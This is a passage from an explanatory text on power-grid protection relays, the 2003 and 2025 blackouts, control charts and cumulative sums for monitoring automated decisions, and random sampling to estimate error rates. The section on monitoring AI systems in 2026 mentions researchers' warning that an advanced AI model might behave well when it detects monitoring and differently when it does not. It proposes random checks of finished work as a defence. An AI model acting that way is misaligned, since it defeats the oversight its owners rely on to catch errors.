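The last row comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry. Operators can start such a check themselves, and an alarm may reach them within seconds, but reading it, working out what happened and choosing a response can easily take minutes.

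### Selectivity and backup

Protection should disconnect as little of the grid as possible, so the relay nearest the fault should act first. Engineers call this selectivity and achieve it by giving each distance relay several zones, with a longer delay for faults further away.

| Zone | Part of the grid covered | Setting in the example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 80% of the line | 32 ohms | None |
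| 2 | The whole line and a little beyond | 48 ohms | 0.3–0.5 seconds |
| 3 | The whole line and all of the next one | 90 ohms | 1 second or more |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because measurements can be off by several per cent. If Zone 1 covered the full 40 ohms, the relay might trip for a fault just inside the next line. A second relay at the far end of the line covers the last fifth.

When a fault occurs on a power line, that line's own relay should clear it within a tenth of a second, and the timers on the backup relays of neighboring lines then reset. If the line's relay or breaker fails, a backup relay trips when its delay runs out. This clears the fault but also disconnects a healthy line.

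### Load shedding and schemes across several sites

Some relays protect the balance of the whole grid instead of one piece of equipment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the grid falls below its normal 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe or 60 in North America. At first it falls at this rate:

fall per second = normal frequency × share of generation lost / (2 × inertia constant)

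The inertia constant is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. If a European grid with a constant of 4 seconds loses 10% of its generation, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.10 / 8, or about 0.6 Hz, each second. Unless something responds, it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

At that point relays in continental Europe start load shedding, cutting off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. They cut off more blocks as the frequency falls, up to roughly half of demand at 48 Hz. People choose the blocks long beforehand. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) required each transmission grid operator to design a defence plan by December 2018, in consultation with its neighbours, regulators and the companies that run local networks.

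Other schemes link equipment at several sites. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, bring 1,600 MW from a remote power station. If one line trips, the other must carry all 1,600 MW. A scheme can detect the loss and disconnect 600 MW of generators at the power station within a few tenths of a second. Engineers decide when the scheme should be active, since disconnecting generators when one line could carry all the power would do harm for no benefit.

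### Choosing and testing the settings

Engineers choose relay settings by simulating faults at many points on the grid and checking which relays would trip, and in what order. Other engineers review the results, and grid owners compare settings with neighbouring owners because their relays have to act in the right sequence. Technicians test a relay by feeding it artificial voltages and currents and timing its response. North American rules require this at least every six years for most relays, or every 12 for those that monitor themselves.

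Protection engineers must balance missed faults against needless trips, the same trade-off a platform faces when choosing a threshold. Suppose a relay misses 1% of real faults and trips needlessly in 0.5% of disturbances elsewhere. If either of two such relays can open the breaker, the pair misses only 0.01% of faults, but needless trips double to about 1%. If both relays must agree, needless trips almost disappear, but misses rise to about 2%. Owners of important lines usually let either relay trip, because an uncleared fault can destroy equipment.

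The calculation assumes that the two relays fail independently. If an engineer has entered the same wrong setting in both, the second relay adds no protection.

### Reviewing every operation

The North American standard PRC-004 gives owners 120 days to identify a misoperation. An owner that cannot find the cause must keep investigating, taking at least one new step every two full calendar quarters, until it finds the cause or formally declares that it cannot. If it suspects another company's equipment, it must notify that company.

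NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, calculates a misoperation rate for each region. ReliabilityFirst defines this rate as misoperations divided by all protection operations. In western North America the rate was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). It was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, when WECC counted 53 misoperations. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, gives a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 in MRO's region, which covers much of the middle of the continent, and projects a similar figure for 2025.

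The misoperation rate can fall without any improvement in protection. A stormy year produces many lightning faults that relays clear correctly, which lowers the rate even if the number of misoperations stays the same.

Incorrect settings were the largest cause of western misoperations in 2024, at 41%, and people control the settings directly. Relays that failed or malfunctioned caused 14%. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, to help protection engineers understand particular events.

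### The Northeast blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S. and Canadian governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate, and it published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines sagged into trees the company had let grow too tall. Relays correctly disconnected each line. The power they had carried shifted to other lines, and more than a dozen smaller lines then failed.

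At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, one of the last strong routes into the Cleveland area, although the line had no fault. It was carrying about 120% of its rated current at about 91% of normal voltage, which the relay's zone 3 setting could not distinguish from a distant short circuit.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. If the line's rated current is 2,000 amperes, a 120% load is 2,400 amperes. At that current and 180,000 volts, the relay measures 75 ohms, which is inside the 90-ohm zone 3, so it trips after its delay. (Real relays also compare the timing of the voltage and current waves, which helps distinguish heavy load from a fault but doesn't always succeed.) The relay operated as its owner had set it. The engineers had intended zone 3 to catch faults that other relays missed, and hadn't allowed for a grid this overloaded.

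Power surged around the gap through Michigan and Ontario, and more than a dozen lines tripped on similar settings. The cascade was essentially over seven minutes after the loss of Sammis-Star, by which time more than 500 generating units had shut down.

Operators could not usefully intervene during those seven minutes, but they had most of the previous hour to act. The Task Force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron would have relieved the Sammis-Star line. Nobody ordered this, because FirstEnergy's staff didn't know how bad conditions were.

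NERC afterwards required owners to check that their relays would not trip under heavy load. Under the current standard, a line relay generally must not trip at 150% of rated current and 85% of normal voltage. In the example, that is 3,000 amperes and 170,000 volts, or about 57 ohms. This falls within the 90-ohm zone, so the owner would have to shorten the zone or reshape it to exclude heavy load.

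### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the outage the most severe blackout on the European grid in more than 20 years and the first of its kind, because the voltage was too high instead of too low.

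Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between generators and other equipment without doing work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output absorbed only 10 at half output. If the plant disconnected, it absorbed none, and the lines it had fed carried less power. Both effects raised the voltage, which could cause another plant to disconnect.

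The sequence below combines the accounts in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (a 2026 briefing by the panel), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small generators start to disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW |
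| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to trip, disconnecting 928 MW within about a second |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the loss of the Granada transformer.

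Many of these plants should have stayed connected. Spain's main grid runs at 400 kilovolts (kV), and plants had to tolerate voltages up to at least 435 kV. Bialek points out that the main grid stayed below that level until 12:33:18, by which time about 2,000 MW had already tripped. The panel found that some owners had set their overvoltage relays below the required limit. Some relays also tripped instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief rise pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some relays measured the voltage away from the plant's grid connection.

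Many plants connect through a transformer to a 220 kV network, where the upper limit is 245 kV. Suppose the transformer gives 233 kV when the main grid is at 405 kV. If the main grid rises quickly to 430 kV, still within its limit, the 220 kV side reaches about 247 kV, which is above its limit. The transformer can adjust its ratio, but only slowly, so a relay on the 220 kV side may trip first. The panel could not establish why many of the other units tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings.

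Load shedding, which is meant to correct a shortage of generation, began as designed but raised the voltage even more. Cutting off customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines. The investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the collapse. The panel's simulations showed that extra inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of the European grid, but that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

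### What the operators could do

Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Staff at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, followed an agreed procedure with their French counterparts. They reconnected lines and reduced exports. This calmed the swings, but it also reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage.

Operators could lower the voltage again with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these during the swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. The other reactors were available, but an operator had to decide to connect each one and then switch it by hand, and there wasn't time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. pv magazine reports that operators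 also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying.

EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warned that so many can make it harder for operators to keep track of the state of the grid. Two large Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and they had reason to prefer an explanation focused on the control room. Red Eléctrica says it "did not fail". The panel avoided assigning liability. In April 2026 Spain's competition and energy regulator opened proceedings against both the grid operator and the big generating companies.

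Most of the panel's recommendations would move decisions out of those last seconds. The panel says grid operators should automate the reactors and check plants' protection settings, including the delays. It also says wind and solar plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage, as Portugal already required of all but small ones. It wants Spain to keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, as the rest of continental Europe does, to leave a margin before plants disconnect. It recommends that defence plans cover fast rises in voltage as well as falls in frequency. The recommendations aren't binding, although Spain began letting renewable plants control voltage in October 2025. Within two months of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) had also called for a review of overvoltage settings.

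The panel also wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator in normal operation, much as PRC-004 requires in North America. Such investigations might have exposed the bad settings earlier, since overvoltage relays had often disconnected Spanish plants before that day, according to EPRI.

### How correct trips add up

Better settings would not remove the problem entirely, because a trip that is right for one piece of equipment can make conditions worse for the next. Suppose five identical lines share 4,000 MW, and a relay disconnects any line that carries more than 1,100 MW. If one line fails, the other four carry 1,000 MW each and stay in service. If a second fails, the remaining three carry 1,333 MW each, and all three trip. This keeps the three lines from overheating but cuts off the full 4,000 MW.

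None of those relays has information about the others. Each measures the voltage and current at its own location, and its setting is safe only for the grid conditions that engineers studied. Engineers normally check that the grid can survive the loss of any single element. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, so nobody can examine them all in detail. A grid can also leave the studied conditions quickly. In July 2025 a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected drop in generation led to growing overloads, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

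Owners could make relays less sensitive, but this exposes their equipment to more damage. The owner of a solar plant pays for a burnt-out inverter, while the cost of a blackout falls mostly on other people. Owners therefore have a reason to set relays to trip too early, so somebody responsible for the whole grid has to set the limits and check them.

### Machine learning in protection

In 2025 and 2026, the relays that trip high-voltage lines still rely almost entirely on settings and logic that engineers specify. Utilities also use software that learns from past recordings to recognise failing equipment, but it generally alerts staff rather than opening breakers.

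Researchers have trained neural networks to detect, classify and locate faults, often with very high accuracy. Most tests have used simulated faults, sometimes with real relay hardware connected to a simulated grid. One reason for this research is that wind and solar plants connect through inverters, electronic devices that limit the current they supply during a fault. A short circuit near such a plant can look much more like ordinary load, which makes conventional settings harder to choose.

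Inverters also make the simulations less trustworthy. Their behaviour depends on manufacturers' software, and Bialek warns that engineers do not yet understand well how thousands of them interact. Real faults are too rare to replace simulations as a test. To show with 95% confidence that a relay misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 faults without a miss, and a single line may have only a few a year.

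An engineer can calculate in advance whether a relay set to 90 ohms will trip under heavy load. The engineer can test a neural network in many cases but usually can't work out how it will respond in every possible one, and the cascades of 2003 and 2025 both began in conditions nobody had planned for. A cautious design would let the neural network adjust settings only within limits engineers had already checked, with a conventional relay as backup. EU law might treat such software as high-risk AI.

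## Monitoring the system's overall behaviour

A relay measures conditions at its own location, and a moderator sees one post at a time. To notice that a whole system has changed, its owners need to track statistics over many decisions, which is called aggregate monitoring. One person can watch a few charts that summarise millions of decisions. But most of these statistics only show that something has changed, so somebody still has to find out whether the decisions are worse.

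### Signals that need no checking of decisions

Software can collect many useful figures without anyone judging whether a decision was right. These are the main ones for a moderation classifier.

| Figure | What a change may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | A broken data feed or a flood of spam | Bad decisions made at the normal pace |
| Share of posts removed | A wrong threshold or a faulty update | Wrongful removals that replace correct ones |
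| Distribution of scores | A change in the posts or the classifier | Posts that keep getting the same wrong score |
| Inputs, such as language or length | Kinds of post that the classifier never trained on | Familiar words with a new meaning |
| Complaints | Wrongful removals that users notice | Missed violations, and users who stay silent |
| Removals reversed on appeal | Errors that a reviewer has confirmed | Errors that nobody appealed |
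| Differences between groups | A fault that affects one group most | Whether the groups' posts really differ |

If removals rise by half in a day, the cause may be a spam campaign that the classifier is handling well or an update that broke the classifier. A reviewer can usually tell which by reading 50 of that day's removals.

A change in the posts themselves is called input drift. One common measure of it, the population stability index, sorts posts into bands and compares each band's share today (a) with its share in a reference period (r):

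index = sum over all bands of (a − r) × ln(a / r)

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means the distribution of scores is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has shifted substantially. Suppose 90% of posts normally get low scores, 9% middling scores and 1% high scores, and today the shares are 85%, 13% and 2%. The index is only about 0.02, although the share of posts with high scores has doubled and removals may have doubled too. A platform that looks for rare violations therefore needs a separate alarm for changes in the share of high scores.

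No measure of inputs or scores will reveal a change in what the inputs mean. If drug dealers adopt a common emoji as a code, the classifier will still score their posts as harmless. The platform will learn of the change only from users or from experts who check decisions.

### Control charts

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day. Experts check 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and normally find that 2% are wrong. The daily figure varies by chance, so the owners need to know how large a rise deserves an investigation. A control chart plots each day's figure against limits that chance alone will seldom cross. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual upper limit for a proportion, which is three standard deviations above the average:

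upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, one standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points and the limit is about 3.3%. The owners therefore investigate whenever the experts find 34 or more errors in a day. If the true rate stays at 2%, a count that high occurs about once in 410 days. If the rate doubles to 4%, the count has roughly an 85% chance of reaching 34 on the first day.

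The chart also has a lower limit, here about 0.7%. A figure below it is worth checking too, because a low count can mean that the experts have become careless rather than that the system has improved.

This formula gives limits that are far too tight for large totals. On the platform that removes 94,750 posts a day, the owners would get an alarm whenever removals moved by more than about 1%, which any weekend or election could cause. For totals like these, they should base the limits on how much past days have actually varied, and compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

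The chart is slow to catch small changes. If the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the chart takes 21 days on average to raise an alarm. The better remedy is a chart that accumulates past results. The owners could instead add rules, such as an alarm after several days in a row above the average, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* points out that extra rules cause many more false alarms.

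### Cumulative sums

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, credits the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It keeps a running total of how far each day's result exceeds a reference value:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here, x_t is the number of errors found on day t, and k is the reference value. The owners get an alarm when the total passes h. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long run of days with few errors could push it far below zero and delay a later alarm.

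Suppose the owners want to catch a lasting rise of one standard deviation, from 20 errors a day to 24.4. They set k halfway between the two, at 22.2, and h at four standard deviations, or 17.7.

| Day | Errors found | Errors minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 27 | +4.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 30 | +7.8 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 26 | +3.8 | 18.0 |

The total passes 17.7 on the fifth day, although no single day came near the control chart's limit of 34.

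### Delay against false alarms

Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table compares the control chart with the cumulative sum at three settings. The average delays for the cumulative sum come from SAS's *XCHART Statement*.

| Method | Days between false alarms | Days to catch a rise to 2.4% | Days to catch a rise to 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 410 | 27 | 1.3 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 3 standard deviations | 118 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
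| Cumulative sum, h = 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

The SAS figures assume that daily results follow a bell curve. Error counts are slightly skewed, so false alarms would be somewhat more frequent in practice. The control chart still detects a jump in the error rate sooner than the sum with h = 4, so many owners would want both.

Delay adds to exposure, the number of bad decisions made before the system stops. At a million decisions a day, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.44% adds about 4,400 errors daily. On average, about 120,000 extra errors accumulate before the control chart raises an alarm, compared with about 37,000 for the cumulative sum at h = 4.

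Raising h from 4 to 5 would add two days and nearly 9,000 bad decisions to each such fault, and would prevent about 0.7 false alarms a year. If a fault like this happens once a year, the lower setting is better unless investigating a false alarm is as bad as making roughly 13,000 bad decisions.

Checking more decisions can make detection faster, false alarms rarer, or both. With 4,000 checks a day instead of 1,000, the same rise is twice as large relative to chance variation, and the sum detects it in 3.3 days with no more false alarms. If the experts take three days to return their verdicts, the fault adds another 13,000 errors during that delay.

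### Real-time monitoring in trading firms

A trading firm cannot wait days for experts to check its orders, so its monitors watch figures that are available immediately, such as order counts, positions and price moves. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders to exchanges. This includes its clients' trading under its code. The monitors look for signs of disorderly trading, including across different markets and products.

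The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The second monitor can be an employee or an outside company, but cannot report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The trader knows the algorithm best and may recognise a fault soonest, but also has profits at stake and may have made the mistake that caused the alert.

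Alerts must come within five seconds of the event. The companion regulation for exchanges, on EUR-Lex, sets the same limit because, according to a recital, alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technology allows to be effective. The faulty program in the earlier exposure example would send 50 bad orders in five seconds. Unless the alert also triggered an automatic halt, the program would send another 600 for each minute staff spent looking for the cause.

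Staff must also get an alert when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time, and the firm must test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

Citigroup had an independent team of this kind when its trader made the typing error of May 2022, but the team did not help that day. The PRA found that the team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. According to the FCA, the team emailed the responsible desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

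### Too many alarms

A firm filters alerts because people can respond to only so many. Suppose a platform runs 500 cumulative sums for different languages, rules and countries, and each raises a false alarm once every 335 days on average. Its staff will get about 45 false alarms a month. If there is one real fault a month, only about 2% of alarms are real, and staff will soon expect to find nothing wrong when they check one.

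Chemical plants have long had the same difficulty, and their industry standards set target alarm rates. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles these targets for each operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
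| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the situation, act and see the plant respond. If the rate stays too high, operators stop believing the alarms and habitually ignore them.

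These numbers are rules of thumb. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Averages can also hide the worst periods. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* describes a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes over half a year but still had alarm floods. Floods tend to come when something has gone wrong, which is when operators most need the alarms.

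By this measure, Citigroup's monitoring was inadequate. The desk on duty received 284 alerts about the erroneous orders while covering for colleagues on leave. At ten minutes per alert, one person would have needed about 47 hours to review them.

Nearly all of those alerts had the same cause, so software could have combined them into one alert showing the total value. Ranking alerts by the money at stake would also have helped. After its smaller trading error in May 2018, Citigroup had recognised that its system didn't rank alerts this way and that staff dealt with them in sequence, whatever their size. Chemical plants also look for the few faulty alarms that go off repeatedly, since fixing those removes a large part of the alarm load with little effort.

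An absence of alarms can also be misleading. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms before the 2003 blackout because their alarm software had failed. Owners can guard against this with regular test alerts. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends planting artificial anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. It also recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving operators the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.

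### When the figures hide a fault

Errors can cancel out in the total number of removals. The platform that removes 94,750 posts a day normally takes down 45,000 violating posts and 49,750 innocent ones. Suppose a bad update causes it to take down 35,000 violating posts and 59,750 innocent ones. The total is the same, but misses have tripled from 5,000 to 15,000, and precision has fallen from 47% to 37%. The owners can catch this only by checking decisions and counting the two kinds of error separately.

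Netting has the same effect in trading. Knight Capital's faulty router built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, but a screen that subtracted sales from purchases would have shown only $350 million.

A fault confined to a small group barely changes the overall error rate. Suppose 1% of a system's decisions concern speakers of one language, and their error rate jumps from 2% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 2.08%, which adds less than one error on average to a daily sample of 1,000. Even the cumulative sum with h = 4 would typically need more than 77 days to detect the change. If experts checked 100 decisions a day from that group alone, a control chart for the group would have a limit of 6.2% and would usually raise the alarm on the first day.

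Separate charts work only for groups that the owners thought to separate. Each additional chart also produces false alarms, so a platform cannot simply monitor every combination of language, age and region. It has to choose the groups for which an error would do the most harm or the classifier had the least training data.

Monitoring can miss slow drift when the baseline moves with it. Suppose the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.005 percentage points a day, and the owners compare each day's rate with the average of the previous 30 days. The true rate is never more than about 0.08 points above that average, far too little to distinguish from chance on any one day, yet after a year the rate has almost doubled to 3.8%. A cumulative sum of deviations from the original 2% would normally raise an alarm within about ten weeks.

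Owners have good reasons to update a baseline, since the seasons and the posts change. They can keep the old baseline alongside the new one and require somebody to explain the difference. They can also run a fixed set of old cases through the system every week. This detects changes in the system, though it won't show how the system handles new kinds of case.

Complaints can fall while errors increase. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts in January, 20% of the affected users appeal, and reviewers restore 2,000 posts. By June there are 15,000 wrongful removals, but the appeal form has become longer and only 8% of affected users complete it, so reviewers restore 1,200 posts. Confirmed errors have fallen by 40%, although wrongful removals have risen by 50%.

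A manager whose bonus depends on that chart has no reason to shorten the form. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a statistic tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, describes workshops where participants raised that problem. It also cites research suggesting that people may not report a problem if doing so is too burdensome or they don't know they can. The platform can check the trend in complaints against a random audit, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

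### Monitoring AI systems in 2026

NIST's report is the fullest recent account of how organisations monitor AI after deployment. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with specialists from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has.

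The report found agreement that monitoring is necessary but few settled methods for doing it. Participants asked how to set baselines and what deviation should trigger a review. Control charts can answer these questions only when someone can count the errors. With generative AI, the report's main subject, there is often no agreed right answer to compare an output with. Judgements about whether an output was right may also arrive late, cost too much or never be made. The report also lists detecting drift and combining logs from many separate computers as barriers.

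Staffing is another barrier, because human monitoring doesn't grow as fast as the systems it covers and qualified people are hard to find. Matthew Arthurs, in the Insurance Thought Leadership opinion article *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, suggests basing the routine level of review on risk and increasing it automatically when the model changes, human overrides jump or complaints rise. That is sensible, but NIST's participants still regarded how often to monitor as an open question.

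The workshops are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. Rao and colleagues quote anonymous participants from notes and don't estimate how many organisations have each problem. Their literature review also stopped in June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work on AI agents.

A control chart is reliable only if the system makes errors at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. Protection relays and moderation classifiers meet that condition because they cannot recognise a check. However, Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that an advanced AI model might behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it doesn't. Owners can make checks harder to recognise by checking a random sample of real work that the system has already finished.

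## Estimating error rates from random samples

Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a day. Experts review 1,000 of them, picked at random so that every decision has the same chance of selection, and find 20 errors. Their best estimate of the error rate is 2%, and the true rate is unlikely to be far from that, even though they reviewed only one decision in 10,000.

### Confidence intervals

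Another 1,000 decisions might have contained 14 errors or 27. A confidence interval shows how much this luck matters. For 20 errors in 1,000, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the experts repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A common approximation for the margin on either side of the estimate is

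margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of decisions checked. Here the margin is 0.87 percentage points.

The total number of decisions doesn't appear in this formula. A fuller calculation multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the total, but that factor is 0.9995 for a million decisions and even closer to 1 for a hundred million. The interval is therefore practically the same for both. The margin depends on the sample size n, which is under a square root, so experts have to check four times as many decisions to halve it.

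If the experts find no errors, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate is probably higher. When a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If a sample of 1,000 has no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, but at 10 million decisions a day that could still mean nearly 30,000 errors a day.

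These estimates are reliable only if the cases are selected at random, which some laws require. Reviewers who pick cases that look odd will overestimate the error rate, and those who take the first thousand each morning will miss errors made at night.

### Sampling a fixed percentage

The EDPS checklist for EU institutions recommends sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10% of the total. The examples below apply that rate to three logs, assuming 2% of the checked decisions turn out to be wrong.

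| Decisions in the log | Checked | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 20,000 | 1.97% to 2.03% |

(Sampling as much as a tenth of the log narrows each interval by about 5%, which the table ignores.)

Checking 10% of cases produces a nearly useless estimate for the smallest log and a needlessly precise one for the largest. A million checks at a minute each would take about 2,100 eight-hour shifts. Ten thousand checks would take 21 shifts and give a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. An institution that decides a few thousand cases a year may have time to check 10% of them, but should probably check more.

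It makes more sense to choose the margin first and work out the number from it:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

To measure an error rate of around 2% to within half a point, experts need to check about 3,000 decisions.

The checklist also recommends that samples include both positive and negative outcomes. On the example platform, which removes 94,750 of its 10 million posts a day, a random sample of 1,000 decisions would include only about nine removals. A separate sample of 1,000 removals would measure their precision to within about three percentage points.

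### Rare errors

Posts that a platform leaves up are harder to audit. If 0.1% of them break the rules, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one violation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If reviewers find exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its value, they would need to read about 96,000 posts.

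Random checks are still the only dependable way to find errors in cases that are never routed to a person, though they find rare errors slowly. In the earlier example with a review band, the system automatically leaves up about 9.75 million posts a day, including about 2,000 violating posts that score too low for review. A reviewer reading those 9.75 million posts at random would find about one violation in every 4,900 posts, or one for every 81 hours of work.

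*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a network where, under some policies, only one in 10,000 to 100,000 of the posts left after automatic removal broke the rules. The company could label about 1,000 posts a day for each policy, and on many days none of them was a violation. On those days, the usual method for estimating uncertainty, which repeatedly resamples the labelled posts, gives a rate of exactly zero.

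The researchers, who worked at Facebook, pooled labels from up to 30 days, because a longer period could hide a sudden rise in violations. For the rarest violations, the company reported an upper bound instead of an estimate. This is prudent, but the bound can be far above the true rate. If 30,000 randomly drawn posts contained no violations, the 3/n rule would give a bound of one in 10,000, even if the true rate was one in 100,000. Labelling more posts would also lower the bound, even if the true rate stayed the same.

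### Stratified sampling and sampling by score

Reviewers find more violations if they look where violations are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the posts into groups and sample some more heavily than others. The uneven sampling distorts the raw error rate, but they can correct it by weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a post with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 posts.

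In this made-up example, a platform has left up a million posts, and 1,000 of them break the rules.

| Score | Posts | Checked | Chance of selection | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 30 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Low | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 13,000 | | 71 | | 1,000 |

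The raw error rate is 71 in 13,000, or 0.55%, which is more than five times too high. Weighting gives the correct rate of 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. A simple random sample would need about 40,000 posts to be as precise as the weighted estimate.

A finer version sets each case's chance of selection in proportion to its score. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson, 2025) uses this method to estimate the number of hate crimes in Swedish police reports. The official count covers only reports that officers have flagged as possible hate crimes. Experts confirmed 2,695 of those for 2022, but the number that officers had missed was unknown.

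The researchers trained a classifier on older reports and used its scores to draw 200 of the 1.46 million reports from 2022. One of the researchers read the sample, rather than the official experts, so some of the labels may be wrong. Their weighted estimate was 6,051 hate crimes, with an interval of 4,955 to 7,147, so officers had failed to flag between 2,260 and 4,452. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports for the same precision. In a separate test on a crime whose true total they knew, the method's typical error with samples of 500 was 102 cases, compared with 600 for simple random sampling.

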